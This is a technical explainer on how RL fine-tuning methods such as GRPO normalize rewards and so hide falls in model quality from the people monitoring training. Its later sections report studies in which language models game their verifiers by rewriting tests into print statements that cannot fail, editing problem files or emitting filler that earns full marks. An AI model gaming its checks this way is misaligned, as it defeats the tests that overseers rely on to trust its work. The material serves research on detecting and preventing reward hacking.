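# What relative and batch-normalized rewards hide from people monitoring RL fine-tuning

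## How RL fine-tuning turns rewards into relative scores

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to write from a large body of text. The model answers a set of prompts, a scorer grades the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make high-graded answers more likely. *GRPO++*, Wolfe's overview of current practice, divides the field by where the grades come from. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), they come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between answers. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual way to train reasoning models, they come from a verifier, an automatic check such as a unit test for code or a match against the known answer to a maths problem.

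In the most common methods, the optimizer receives a score for how each answer did relative to others from the same training step, rather than the reward itself. These relative scores stay the same if every answer gets worse by the same amount, and they don't set any answer apart if all of them exploit the same flaw in the scorer. People monitoring the run then have to find the absolute reward level somewhere else, and where they can find it depends on which part of the calculation removed it.

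### One training step

Each training step begins with a sample of prompts, and the model writes several answers to each one. An answer, or a complete run if the model works as an agent, is called a rollout. The rollouts for one prompt form a group, and all the rollouts in the step form the batch. For Olmo 3, an open model that Wolfe uses as an example, the batch held 512 rollouts, with 8 for each of 64 prompts.

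The verifier or reward model then gives each rollout a raw reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A short formula converts the raw rewards into advantages. The optimizer raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in rollouts with positive advantages and lowers it for those in rollouts with negative ones. The size of the advantage determines how strongly it does this, usually with a cap on how far the probability can move in one update. The updated model answers the next prompts, and the cycle repeats.

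### Why subtract a baseline

REINFORCE, the oldest method, can work without converting rewards into relative scores. The optimizer pushes up each rollout's probability in proportion to its raw reward. If four rollouts earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, all four get a strong push upward. The useful part is the slightly stronger push for the better two, but randomness in which answers were sampled can easily obscure it. Subtracting a number called the baseline, here 0.85, from each reward changes the pushes to +0.05, −0.05, +0.05 and −0.05.

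Subtracting the baseline does not change the direction of learning on average, because probabilities sum to one and an equal push on every possible answer cancels out. It does reduce the variance of the update, meaning how much the update varies from one sample to the next. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes a baseline that takes very little compute, the moving average of all rewards so far in training. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the default algorithm for RLHF, uses a baseline that takes more compute, a value model, which is another network that learns during the run to predict the reward. According to the paper, PPO can need four models in memory at once: the model in training, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value model.

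In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value model. A value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, and it is hard to train well because usually only the last token of an answer receives a reward. Shao's team instead sampled 64 answers to each question and used the group's average reward as the baseline.

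DeepSeekMath also justifies the relative score by noting that reward models typically learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. The usual training loss for a reward model depends only on the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score on that prompt would not change the loss. Because the data don't determine the overall level of the scores, subtracting the group mean loses little information. With a pass/fail verifier, however, a group mean of 0.2 means that one in five answers passed, and subtracting it discards that pass rate.

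### The formulas

Write rᵢ for the raw reward of rollout i, Aᵢ for its advantage, and m and s for the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. GRPO uses group normalization:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Dr. GRPO, which Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), keeps the subtraction and drops the division, because the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model:

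Aᵢ = rᵢ − m

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the method that Ahmadian and colleagues recommend, subtracts the mean of the other rollouts in the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (mean of the other rewards in the group)

RLOO leaves each rollout out of its own baseline, so the baseline is independent of the answer being scored. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason the estimate stays exactly unbiased. In practice, RLOO's advantage differs little from Dr. GRPO's. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that Dr. GRPO's advantage, rᵢ − m, is always (G − 1)/G times RLOO's, where G is the group size. For a group of four the factor is three quarters, and changing the learning rate can compensate for it.

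Other methods normalize over the whole batch, which practitioners call whitening. With M and S for the batch mean and standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − M) / S

The main algorithm in *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula after deducting a penalty for drifting from the reference model. PPO practice is similar, except that whitening comes after the value model has supplied its baseline. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces the few lines of code that do this. The same function can also whiten the rewards earlier and then add their mean back, which preserves their average level, but the later whitening step still subtracts the advantages' mean.

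Hu and colleagues also offer a two-step version for harder tasks, which subtracts the group mean and then whitens the result over the batch.

Other methods normalize rewards with running statistics, which cover earlier steps as well as the current one. The PPO-max recipe in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) subtracts a running mean from each reward, divides by a running standard deviation, and clips the result to a fixed range.

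### Shifting and scaling the rewards

Two lines of algebra show what normalization removes. Take any set of rewards that a method normalizes together.

Adding a constant c to every reward also raises the mean m by c, so each reward's difference from the mean stays the same: (rᵢ + c) − (m + c) = rᵢ − m. Because s depends only on these differences, it stays the same too.

Multiply every reward by a positive constant k: the numerator becomes k(rᵢ − m), the denominator becomes ks, and k cancels.

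Adding the same constant to every reward in a set changes no advantage if the method subtracts the set's current mean. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves the advantages unchanged only if the method also divides by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO and RLOO skip this division, so halving every reward halves every advantage. The *GRPO Trainer* documentation for Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library warns that without it, the size of the update depends on the raw reward scale.

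Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so rescaling the rewards does change the advantages very slightly. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.0001. With a standard deviation of 0.05, this shrinks the advantages by about 0.2 percent. Adding the same amount to every reward still leaves the advantages exactly unchanged.

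Suppose four rollouts for prompt A earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and four for prompt B earn 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The group means are 0.85 and 0.15, and both standard deviations are 0.05, so GRPO gives +1, −1, +1, −1 for both prompts. Some trainers use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 rather than G, and get ±0.87 for both prompts. The table shows what each formula returns when these eight rollouts make up the whole batch.

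| Method | Subtracts | Divides by | Prompt A (0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8) | Prompt B (0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | group mean | group standard deviation | +1, −1, +1, −1 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| Dr. GRPO | group mean | nothing | +0.05, −0.05, +0.05, −0.05 | +0.05, −0.05, +0.05, −0.05 |
| RLOO | mean of the other three | nothing | +0.07, −0.07, +0.07, −0.07 | +0.07, −0.07, +0.07, −0.07 |
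| Whitening over the batch | batch mean | batch standard deviation | +1.13, +0.85, +1.13, +0.85 | −0.85, −1.13, −0.85, −1.13 |
| Two-step REINFORCE++ | group mean, then batch mean | batch standard deviation of the centred rewards | +1, −1, +1, −1 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |

A and B could also be the same prompt early and late in a run. Someone who saw only the GRPO advantages could not tell that the rewards had fallen from around 0.85 to around 0.15.

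### What group and batch normalization discard

Group normalization removes each prompt's reward level separately. If one prompt's rewards rise by 0.3 and another's fall by 0.5, the advantages don't change as long as the differences within each group stay the same. Hu and colleagues object that, in training, the model earns credit for beating its own other samples on that prompt, not for being "globally good". The two-step version also hides these changes in level, because whitening over the batch cannot restore a prompt's level once the group mean has been subtracted.

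Batch normalization keeps the differences between prompts. In the table, a reward of 0.8 is the worst result on prompt A but still gets +0.85, while 0.2, the best result on prompt B, gets −0.85. Olaleye and colleagues describe a general tendency for answers to easy prompts to get positive advantages. However, batch normalization removes the overall reward level of the batch, so subtracting 0.1 from all eight rewards would leave every batch-normalized value in the table unchanged.

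Hu and colleagues call their method global normalization, where "global" means across the prompts in a single step, not across steps. They argue that with 1,024 or more rollouts, the batch mean and standard deviation settle into stable constants. This stability is only against sampling noise within a step. If the model gets worse over a hundred steps, the batch mean falls too.

Normalizing rewards with running statistics partly hides a decline. After a sudden drop, the normalized rewards stay low until the historical mean catches up, but a decline that is slow relative to the length of the history may hardly show.

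Constants fixed before training, by contrast, don't change as the model changes. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes PPO implementations that estimate the mean and standard deviation once, from the initial model, and use them for the whole run. *The N+ Implementation Details* describes a related method, which shifts the reward model's scores so that the reference summaries in the dataset average zero. A mean score of 2 is then two points above that reward model's average score for the reference summaries, whether at step 10 or step 10,000. Both methods give absolute signals, which are measured against a standard that stays fixed during the run, whereas an advantage from any row of the table is a relative signal.

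### Groups with nothing to compare

A group is uniform if all its rollouts receive the same reward. Group normalization then gives every rollout an advantage of zero. Bay and Yearick used one 8-billion-parameter model's success rates on 215,608 maths problems to calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be uniform. Uniform groups contribute nothing to the GRPO update, but they can still appear in logs, as they did in the unfiltered reward log from the training runs behind *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026). Under batch normalization, a uniform group can have nonzero advantages because its shared reward may differ from the batch mean.

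Dynamic sampling discards uniform groups and samples new ones until the batch is full. This keeps groups that provide no learning signal out of the batch, but it can also distort the logged average reward.

### Normalization is there for the optimizer

People justify all these formulas as ways to save memory, reduce variance or keep update steps a sensible size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that practitioners normalize advantages, even though this changes the exact direction of the gradient, because very large advantages make updates too aggressive and tiny ones make them vanish. Disputes over the methods are also about optimization, such as which estimate is biased or which run generalizes better. Hiding the reward level is a side effect, and people can avoid it without giving up normalization, because the trainer can record the raw rewards before applying the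 formula. Hugging Face's trainer logs their mean, along with the fraction of samples that come from groups whose rewards are all equal.

### Advantage, raw reward and true quality

Recording the raw reward recovers the level of the scorer's grades. The advantage, which the optimizer uses, doesn't include this level. The raw reward is called a proxy reward because training uses it as a stand-in for the quality people want. True quality is how well a rollout does the intended task, whatever grade it got, and neither the raw reward nor the advantage measures it.

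Suppose the verifier for a coding task runs a handful of tests, and a rollout simply returns the outputs those tests expect. This is a reward hack, a rollout that earns a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. Its raw reward is 1, but its true quality is close to zero. Under group normalization, its advantage is positive if some other rollouts in the group failed the tests and zero if they all passed.

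A higher raw reward can fail to reflect better answers, even without any deliberate trick. Olaleye and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, using a weighted sum of three rewards, and compared their method with an existing one called GDPO. Their method reached a higher training reward in all seven paired runs, averaging 1.130 against GDPO's 1.089. On prompts held out from training, its accuracy was 0.438 against GDPO's 0.446, a difference well within noise. Someone comparing only the reward curves would have seen a clear advantage that the held-out prompts did not confirm. Held-out accuracy is also an automatic score and only a proxy for true quality, though a closer one than the training reward.

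## What training dashboards show when absolute quality falls

Suppose the model gets worse between two training steps, and every rollout in the new batch scores 0.3 lower than it would have before. Group normalization still produces the same advantages. In a typical GRPO run, the only numbers on the dashboard that change are the averages of the raw reward.

The table shows what happens to logged metrics when absolute quality falls in four open-source trainers: Hugging Face's TRL, verl, RLinf and NVIDIA's NeMo RL. The metric names come from Hugging Face's current trainer documentation, RLinf's *Training Metrics*, NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* and, for verl, AgentScope's *trinity.trainer.verl.utils module*, which adapts verl's metric code. The last column assumes group normalization and constant answer length.

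| Quantity | Names in the logs | If every reward falls by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean raw reward | TRL `reward`; verl `critic/score/mean`; RLinf `rollout/rewards`; NeMo RL `total_reward` averages | Falls |
| Spread of rewards | TRL `reward_std` | No change |
| Share of samples in uniform groups | TRL `frac_reward_zero_std` | No change |
| Mean advantage | verl `critic/advantages/mean`; RLinf `rollout/advantages_mean` | Stays at or near zero |
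| Largest and smallest advantage | verl `critic/advantages/max` and `critic/advantages/min`; RLinf `rollout/advantages_max` and `rollout/advantages_min` | No change |
| Policy loss | TRL `loss`; NeMo RL `loss`; RLinf `train/actor/policy_loss` | No change, often near zero |
| Size of the gradient | TRL `grad_norm`; RLinf `train/actor/grad_norm` | No change |
| Share of updates that hit the cap | TRL `clip_ratio/region_mean`; RLinf `train/actor/clip_fraction` | No change |
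| Randomness of the model's word choice | TRL `entropy`; NeMo RL `approx_entropy` | No change |

With a pass/fail verifier, a 0.3 drop in average reward means the pass rate fell by 30 percentage points. If the model's chance of passing falls from 65 to 35 percent on every prompt, the standard deviation of the reward, which is √(p(1 − p)) for pass rate p, stays at 0.48. The share of groups of eight that are uniform (all pass or all fail) also stays at about 3 percent. A fall from 50 to 20 percent would change both metrics, lowering the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.4 and raising the share of uniform groups from about 1 percent to 17. But a rise from 50 to 80 percent would change them in exactly the same way.

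If the trainer keeps a value model, which GRPO does not, a sudden drop in reward also shows up in that model's curves. Its predictions are too high right after the drop, so its error (`train/critic/value_loss` in RLinf) jumps. Its average prediction then falls too.

WalkingLabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary* advises watching the mean advantage for "sign flips or collapse". This makes sense for uncentred advantages, but group normalization or whitening sets the mean to zero, so a sign flip afterwards usually reflects rounding or how the trainer weights long answers.

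### Why the loss can read zero

In a May 2025 forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a TRL user posted the full log of a run that trained a model to suggest settings for database queries. The loss was 0.0 at every logged step. The gradient norm stayed between 0.07 and 0.12, and the mean reward between 1.46 and 1.99. The user asked whether the model had trained at all.

The zero comes from how GRPO computes the loss. It multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. On the first pass over a fresh batch, these are the same model, so every ratio is 1 and the loss is minus the average advantage. For two rollouts with advantages +1 and −1 and ratios ρ₁ and ρ₂, the loss is (ρ₂ − ρ₁)/2, which is zero when both ratios are 1. But raising ρ₁ or lowering ρ₂ makes the loss negative,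 so its slope isn't zero and the optimizer still updates the model.

A reply in the thread explained the small remaining loss. The user's version of TRL added a penalty of 0.04 times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have drifted from the reference model's. With a divergence of 0.00055, the penalty is 0.000022, almost exactly the average loss that TRL printed at the end of the run. The step-by-step log probably rounded it to zero. TRL now sets the penalty's weight to zero by default, so a new run with default settings wouldn't include it.

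The reply also took the nonzero gradients as proof that the model was training. They show that the weights were changing, but the reward gives little sign that the model was improving. It was 1.69 at the first logged step and 1.74 at the last, with swings of several tenths in between. Gradients can also come from parts of the loss that don't depend on the reward. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six buckets by how much the rewards varied within each prompt. The gradient from the task shrank as the variance fell, but the gradient from the KL and entropy terms was the same size in every bucket, so it dominated the update where the variance was lowest.

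Whether the loss starts at exactly zero depends on how the trainer averages it. Group normalization subtracts a mean in which every rollout has equal weight. If the trainer averages the loss within each rollout and then across rollouts, the weights stay equal and the total is zero. If it averages over all tokens at once, longer rollouts count for more, so the total can differ from zero. For example, if one rollout has advantage +1 and 100 tokens and the other has advantage −1 and 300 tokens, the average advantage per token is (100 − 300)/400 = −0.5, and the loss is +0.5. If the lengths are swapped, the loss is −0.5.

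NeMo RL's `token_level_loss` setting controls whether the loss is averaged over tokens. In NVIDIA's example of a 10-token and a 1,000-token response, averaging over tokens gives the long one about 99 percent of the update. The formula in TRL's documentation also averages over tokens. PPO in verl instead whitens the advantages over response tokens, so their average is zero across tokens but not necessarily across rollouts.

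The loss can also be nonzero for other reasons. Several passes over one batch move the ratios away from 1. NeMo RL can also drop truncated answers from the loss while still counting them in the baseline, so the remaining advantages don't sum to zero. The loss doesn't reflect the reward level in any of these cases. A token-averaged loss of +0.5 means the shorter answers did better, and it would still be +0.5 if every reward fell by 0.3.

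### One name for several quantities

The mean raw reward can be hard to identify in training logs, even for someone who knows to watch it. A 2025 copy of Hugging Face's *Logging* page defines TRL's `reward` as the mean after group-wise normalization, but also tells users to expect it to rise in a successful run. The mean of group-normalized rewards is always zero, so the definition and the advice can't both be right.

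At the first step logged in the forum thread, the two scoring functions averaged 1.000 and 0.686, and `reward` was 1.686, their sum. The field therefore held raw rewards in the version that user had installed, which matches Hugging Face's current documentation. The same check works on other logs. `reward` is raw if it equals the weighted sum of its components, but not if it stays at zero while they vary.

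TRL's `reward_std` has changed meaning as well. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines it as the average standard deviation within groups, while the current version defines it as the standard deviation over the full batch. Swift's trainer uses the same name for the within-group average. For the eight rewards in the first table of worked advantages, the within-group figure is 0.05 and the full-batch figure is 0.35. The difference matters most when learning has stopped. If half the prompts always pass and half always fail, every advantage is zero, yet the full-batch figure is 0.5, the highest standard deviation a pass/fail reward can have.

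Other fields differ in what somebody has already subtracted or divided by:

- TRL's PPO trainer logs `objective/scores`, the scorer's grades, and `objective/rlhf_reward`, which also includes the KL penalty. The second can fall because the model has drifted, with no change in its grades.
- NeMo RL logs only the total reward by default. If a formatting reward rises by 0.3 while a correctness reward of equal weight falls by 0.3, the total stays flat.
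- A helper function in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.experience.metric_utils* divides by the batch size it receives, even if some values are missing. With 480 rewards of 0.6 and a batch size of 512, the logged mean is 0.56.
- RLinf divides `env/reward` by episode length. An agent that succeeds in 80 percent of its 40-step episodes gets 0.02, and so does one that succeeds in 40 percent of its 20-step episodes. RLinf recommends `env/success_once`, the plain success rate, instead.

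### Wrappers that rescale the reward

In games and robotics, and in language-agent projects that borrow their tools, normalization can happen before the trainer receives a reward. Gymnasium, the standard interface for simulated environments in these fields, has a wrapper (a layer of code around the environment that changes its output) that divides each reward by a running estimate of the spread of returns. The example in Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.vector.stateful_reward* runs the same random actions with and without the wrapper. The mean reward is −0.034 without it and −0.160 with it, so identical behaviour looks nearly five times worse.

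The wrapper doesn't subtract a mean, so a shift in the rewards doesn't disappear completely, but a change in their scale can largely disappear once the running spread has adjusted to it.

In Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, the order of the wrappers determines whether the log holds raw or normalized rewards. The VecNormalize wrapper rescales rewards by default, and the VecMonitor wrapper records the rewards it receives from the layer it encloses. If VecMonitor encloses the raw environment and VecNormalize goes around both, the log holds raw rewards. If VecMonitor goes on last, the log holds normalized ones. Stable-Baselines3's *Vectorized Environments* also documents `get_original_reward()`, which returns the unnormalized rewards from the latest step.

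### How quality can fall when every update favours the better rollouts

Scores can fall even though every update favours the better rollouts. The gradient only describes the effect of a very small step, on the prompts in the batch, for rollouts that the current model generated and the current scorer graded.

In practice, training steps aren't very small. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports that a GRPO run's accuracy was 0.034 lower with the learning rate doubled and 0.111 lower with it tripled, using the same advantage formula at every rate. The interval around the larger figure runs from a loss of 0.224 to a gain of 0.003, so tripling the rate may have done no harm.

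Prompts also share one set of weights, so an update that improves the answers to one prompt can worsen the answers to another, and group normalization never compares the two. Wang and colleagues describe a related failure, which they call template collapse, in agents that act over several turns. The agent's reasoning turns into stock text that varies from sample to sample but hardly depends on the task. In their runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, entropy stayed high while the link between reasoning and input weakened, and then the success rate fell. This comes close to a recorded case of performance falling while the dashboard looked normal. However, their plots of those runs show success, entropy and the link to the input but not the advantages, so it is an inference from the formula that the advantages would also have looked normal.

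A third cause is a mismatch between two copies of the model. Most trainers generate rollouts in a separate, faster program, which needs the new weights after every update. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, treats this transfer as a hidden stage of the algorithm because, if it fails, an old model keeps generating the rollouts and the loss doesn't reveal the failure. The advantages also look normal, since the trainer computes them from the rollouts it receives. Even with the right weights, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. NeMo RL logs this gap as `gen_kl_error` and `token_mult_prob_error`. NVIDIA suggests investigating if the first spikes above 0.001, and suspecting a problem with the weight updates if the second climbs steeply past 1 or 2 percent.

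The scorer can change too. If a test server starts timing out, or a company updates the model that acts as judge, every reward can drop, lowering the mean raw reward, even though the answers are as good as before. Verma says that when a run on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, seems broken, the most common cause is the code that extracts the final answer.

The mean raw reward can also stay flat while answer quality falls. Verma trained a search agent using F1, a score for partial overlap with the correct answer, as the reward. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

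### Are absolute reward values meaningless?

In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay (2026) rightly tells readers monitoring GRPO not to treat the loss as a measure of progress. The guide also argues that "absolute reward values are meaningless" because GRPO normalizes advantages within groups, and that the distribution of rewards is what matters.

This is true of the gradient in standard GRPO. *Training Metrics*, part of the documentation for the image-generation trainer verl-omni, limits the claim to groups with zero spread, which contribute no gradient "regardless of absolute reward". The broader claim fails as a rule for monitoring, even on von Csefalvay's own example. Four rollouts earn 0, 0, 1 and 0 early in training and 1, 1, 1 and 1 later, so the mean rises from 0.25 to 1 and the spread falls to zero. If the later rewards were all 0 instead, the spread and the advantages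 would be the same, and only the mean would show that the model had lost the ability to solve the problem rather than mastered it.

Von Csefalvay's main alert fires when the reward spread drops below about 0.05. It would not fire if every reward fell by 0.3, because the spread would stay the same. Von Csefalvay also assumes that TRL's `reward_std` measures the spread within groups. TRL currently computes it over the full batch, so the alert could fail to fire even when the rewards within each group are identical.

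Von Csefalvay's recommended dashboard is better than the slogan. It puts mean reward on the primary panel, right after the spread, with a note to interpret it with caution. The caution is fair because the mean can rise while the model gets worse at the task.

### A run that looked dead

People can also read too much into a low reward. Verma describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition maths, with a pass/fail reward and eight attempts per problem. On about 70 percent of steps, the log showed a reward of 0.0, a loss of exactly 0 and every ratio at 1.0. The run looked so broken that Verma's team drafted the order to stop it.

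On those steps every attempt at every problem had failed, so every group was uniform. On the other steps the reward averaged 0.48, and Verma reports that the model was learning steadily across them. The 0.48 average shows that the model could solve some of the problems and that the optimizer had successes to reinforce. It doesn't establish steady learning by itself, because a step with some successes can't average zero.

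In *EP-GRPO* (2026), a standard GRPO run on the MATH dataset produced uniform groups on 59 percent of its 16,882 steps, and the share rose from 54 percent early in training to 62 percent late. Every response in a uniform group gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero. A loss of zero on most steps is therefore weak evidence that a run has failed.

Some runs with this signature really are failing. In an earlier attempt, Verma's team trained a model on a task far beyond its reach, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for all 156 steps. On any single all-fail step, the two runs would have looked the same. To distinguish such runs, Verma recommends logging the share of uniform groups from the first step, split into all-pass and all-fail groups. Verma also sets a stopping rule before launch, which ends the run if a preset number of initial steps produce no nonzero reward and no group with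 mixed results.

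## Why a reward hack disappears from the training signal as it spreads

When every rollout in a step passes, the advantages are all zero, just as they are when every rollout fails, and some or all of those passes may come from hacking. Suppose one rollout in a group rewrites the tests it is meant to pass, while the others try to solve the problem and fail. GRPO gives the hacking rollout the largest advantage it can. As more rollouts in the group hack, each of them gets a smaller advantage. Once they all hack, their advantages are zero, so the reward neither reinforces nor discourages the hack.

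### How the push shrinks

Take a group of K rollouts (the group size, G in the earlier formulas). Of these, k pass and earn a reward of a, and the rest fail and earn b. The group mean is b + (a − b)k/K, so each pass lies (a − b)(K − k)/K above it. The sample standard deviation is (a − b)√(k(K − k)/(K(K − 1))). Dividing the first by the second cancels a − b and leaves the advantage of a pass:

A = √((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk))

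*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to decide which groups to check for hacks. The table applies it to a group of 16, with the mean and spread calculated from rewards of 1 and 0. The total push is the number of passes times the advantage of each pass.

| Passes (k) | Mean reward | Spread of rewards | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Total push on passes |
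|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | +3.75 | −0.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.45 | +1.68 | −0.56 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.97 | −0.97 | 7.75 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.45 | +0.56 | −1.68 | 6.71 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −3.75 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

If every pass in a group of 16 is a hack, a lone hack gets 15 times the push that each hack gets when there are 15. The total push and the spread of rewards both rise until half the group hacks, then fall to zero when the whole group does. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, shows the same pattern. Its advantage for a pass falls from 0.94 when there is one pass to 0.06 when there are 15, and its total push peaks at 4 when half the group passes.

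As hacking spreads, more hacks fall in groups where most attempts pass, so each hack is reinforced only weakly. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, when hacking spread despite a weak penalty, the share of hacks that fell in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80 percent.

### Mastery gives the same curve

The formula doesn't depend on how a rollout passed, so a model that learns to solve a problem properly goes through the same table from top to bottom. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), a paper on compute efficiency, finds that the GRPO gradient is largest at a success rate of 0.5 and shrinks as the rate approaches 0 or 1. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

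In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems both ways, with groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty. In one run, a rule-based checker compared each final answer with the known one. The share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 percent, which the team attributes to a growing number of groups with only correct answers. Accuracy on olympiad problems peaked at 46.3 percent at step 750 and fell to 43.0 percent by step 1,090.

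In the other run, a language model graded the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy reached 44.0 percent over the first 300 steps. The answers then grew longer, because wordier ones earned higher grades. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps, while the reward settled at 1.0. The model was now writing memorized filler unrelated to the question.

When every rollout scores 1.0, the rewards in each group are identical, so every advantage is zero. The filler therefore produced the same advantages as a problem the model had mastered, and the same average raw reward of 1.0.

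### When the hack replaces failures

As the hack spreads, its effect on the mean raw reward depends on which rollouts it replaces. If it replaces failures, the mean rises, which looks like progress.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) followed this process in two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion). They trained both models with GRPO for 200 steps on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems, with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. A rollout received a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt told them to.

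Both models went through the same three phases in all five random seeds. For about the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but with checks that their own solutions failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that can't fail, and this hack took over. It spread quickly partly because, as the table shows, a single rollout that passes by printing gets +3.75 when the other 15 compile but fail.

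After training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9 percent of the time and Llama 78.9 percent on test problems where they could still rewrite the tests. When they couldn't rewrite the tests, they solved 1.2 and 1.9 percent of the problems, respectively. The same models solved 15.2 and 6.8 percent after ordinary training, which never gave them that access. Two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, ended with hack rates of 79.0 and 75.2 percent under the same protocol.

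If rollouts hacked independently at these rates, about 98 percent of Phi-4-mini's groups of 16 would consist entirely of hacks, compared with about 2 percent of Llama's. Phi-4-mini would then have had almost no reward signal, while most of Llama's groups would still have reinforced the hack.

Wu and Tang also tested why the models went back to hacking. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama still went back to hacking. They then capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. With lower caps, both models returned to hacking sooner. This is good evidence that scarce rewards for honest solutions help the hack spread, at least where rewriting the tests is this easy.

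### When the hack replaces correct answers

Suppose a prompt produces a group of 12 correct answers and 4 failures, and later in training it produces 12 hacks and 4 failures. The mean reward is 0.75 both times, and the spread and advantages are also the same, so neither the training signal nor the raw reward reflects the change.

A hack and a correct answer in the same group get equal advantages, so it isn't obvious why one would displace the other. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe two reasons. The first is that the model samples the commoner answer more often, and so reinforces it more often. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers and V for the total probability of passing. If each prompt had its own separate parameters, the logarithm of p₁/p₂ would change at a rate proportional to

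(p₁ − p₂)(1 − V)

A hack that is already more common than the correct answer gains share as long as some rollouts fail. When every rollout passes, V is 1 and the drift stops, so the hack stays at the share it has reached.

The other reason is that the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Overriding the tests can work on every programming problem, while the correct solution to one problem may be useless for the next. When the verifier accepts the hack on one prompt, the model can become more likely to use it on others, and a rejection can make it less likely to.

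Li, Pandey and Chen tested this on single-digit multiplication, using a model small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. They trained it with GRPO, using groups of eight answers, and varied how many of the 64 prompts shared the same rewarded wrong answer. The hacks' share of rewarded answers fell by about 10 percentage points during training when each prompt had its own wrong answer, but rose by 66 points when all 64 prompts shared one.

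They also compared two repairs to a faulty verifier. One stopped the verifier from accepting the same wrong answer on every prompt, and the other fixed an equal number of scattered errors. The verifier's reward stayed at 0.973 or above after both repairs, but true accuracy differed between them by 8 points at one learning rate and by 38 at a higher one. The model is tiny and the researchers planted the hacks, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to large language models. The comparison still shows that a high raw reward can reveal little about which answers earned it.

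In practice, a hack can replace both failures and correct answers in the same run. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that involved combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could also edit the files that stated the problem and tested the answer. Before RL, they were fine-tuned on about 15,600 sample solutions, 1.2 percent of which were hacks.

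Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacked almost never at first, but their hacking rates peaked at 80 to 90 percent during RL and exceeded 96 percent in the final evaluation. Some models started hacking after their honest performance had levelled off, while others switched from correct solutions to the hack.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports a run in which the acceptance rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. Hacks therefore grew from 39 to 97 percent of all answers, but only about half of that growth appeared in the raw reward.

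### When every rollout hacks

Once a group consists entirely of hacks, penalizing them may have no effect on training. Suppose a detector catches all 16 and the trainer deducts 2 from each reward, lowering it from 3.5 to 1.5. The group mean also falls by 2, so every advantage stays at zero.

*TAR* (2026), a paper on training agents to search more efficiently, proves a more general result for groups whose rollouts start with equal rewards. Even if the penalty varies between rollouts, its overall size has almost no effect, and only the pattern of differences matters. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that bonuses can cancel too, since giving every correct rollout the same bonus leaves the normalized advantages unchanged.

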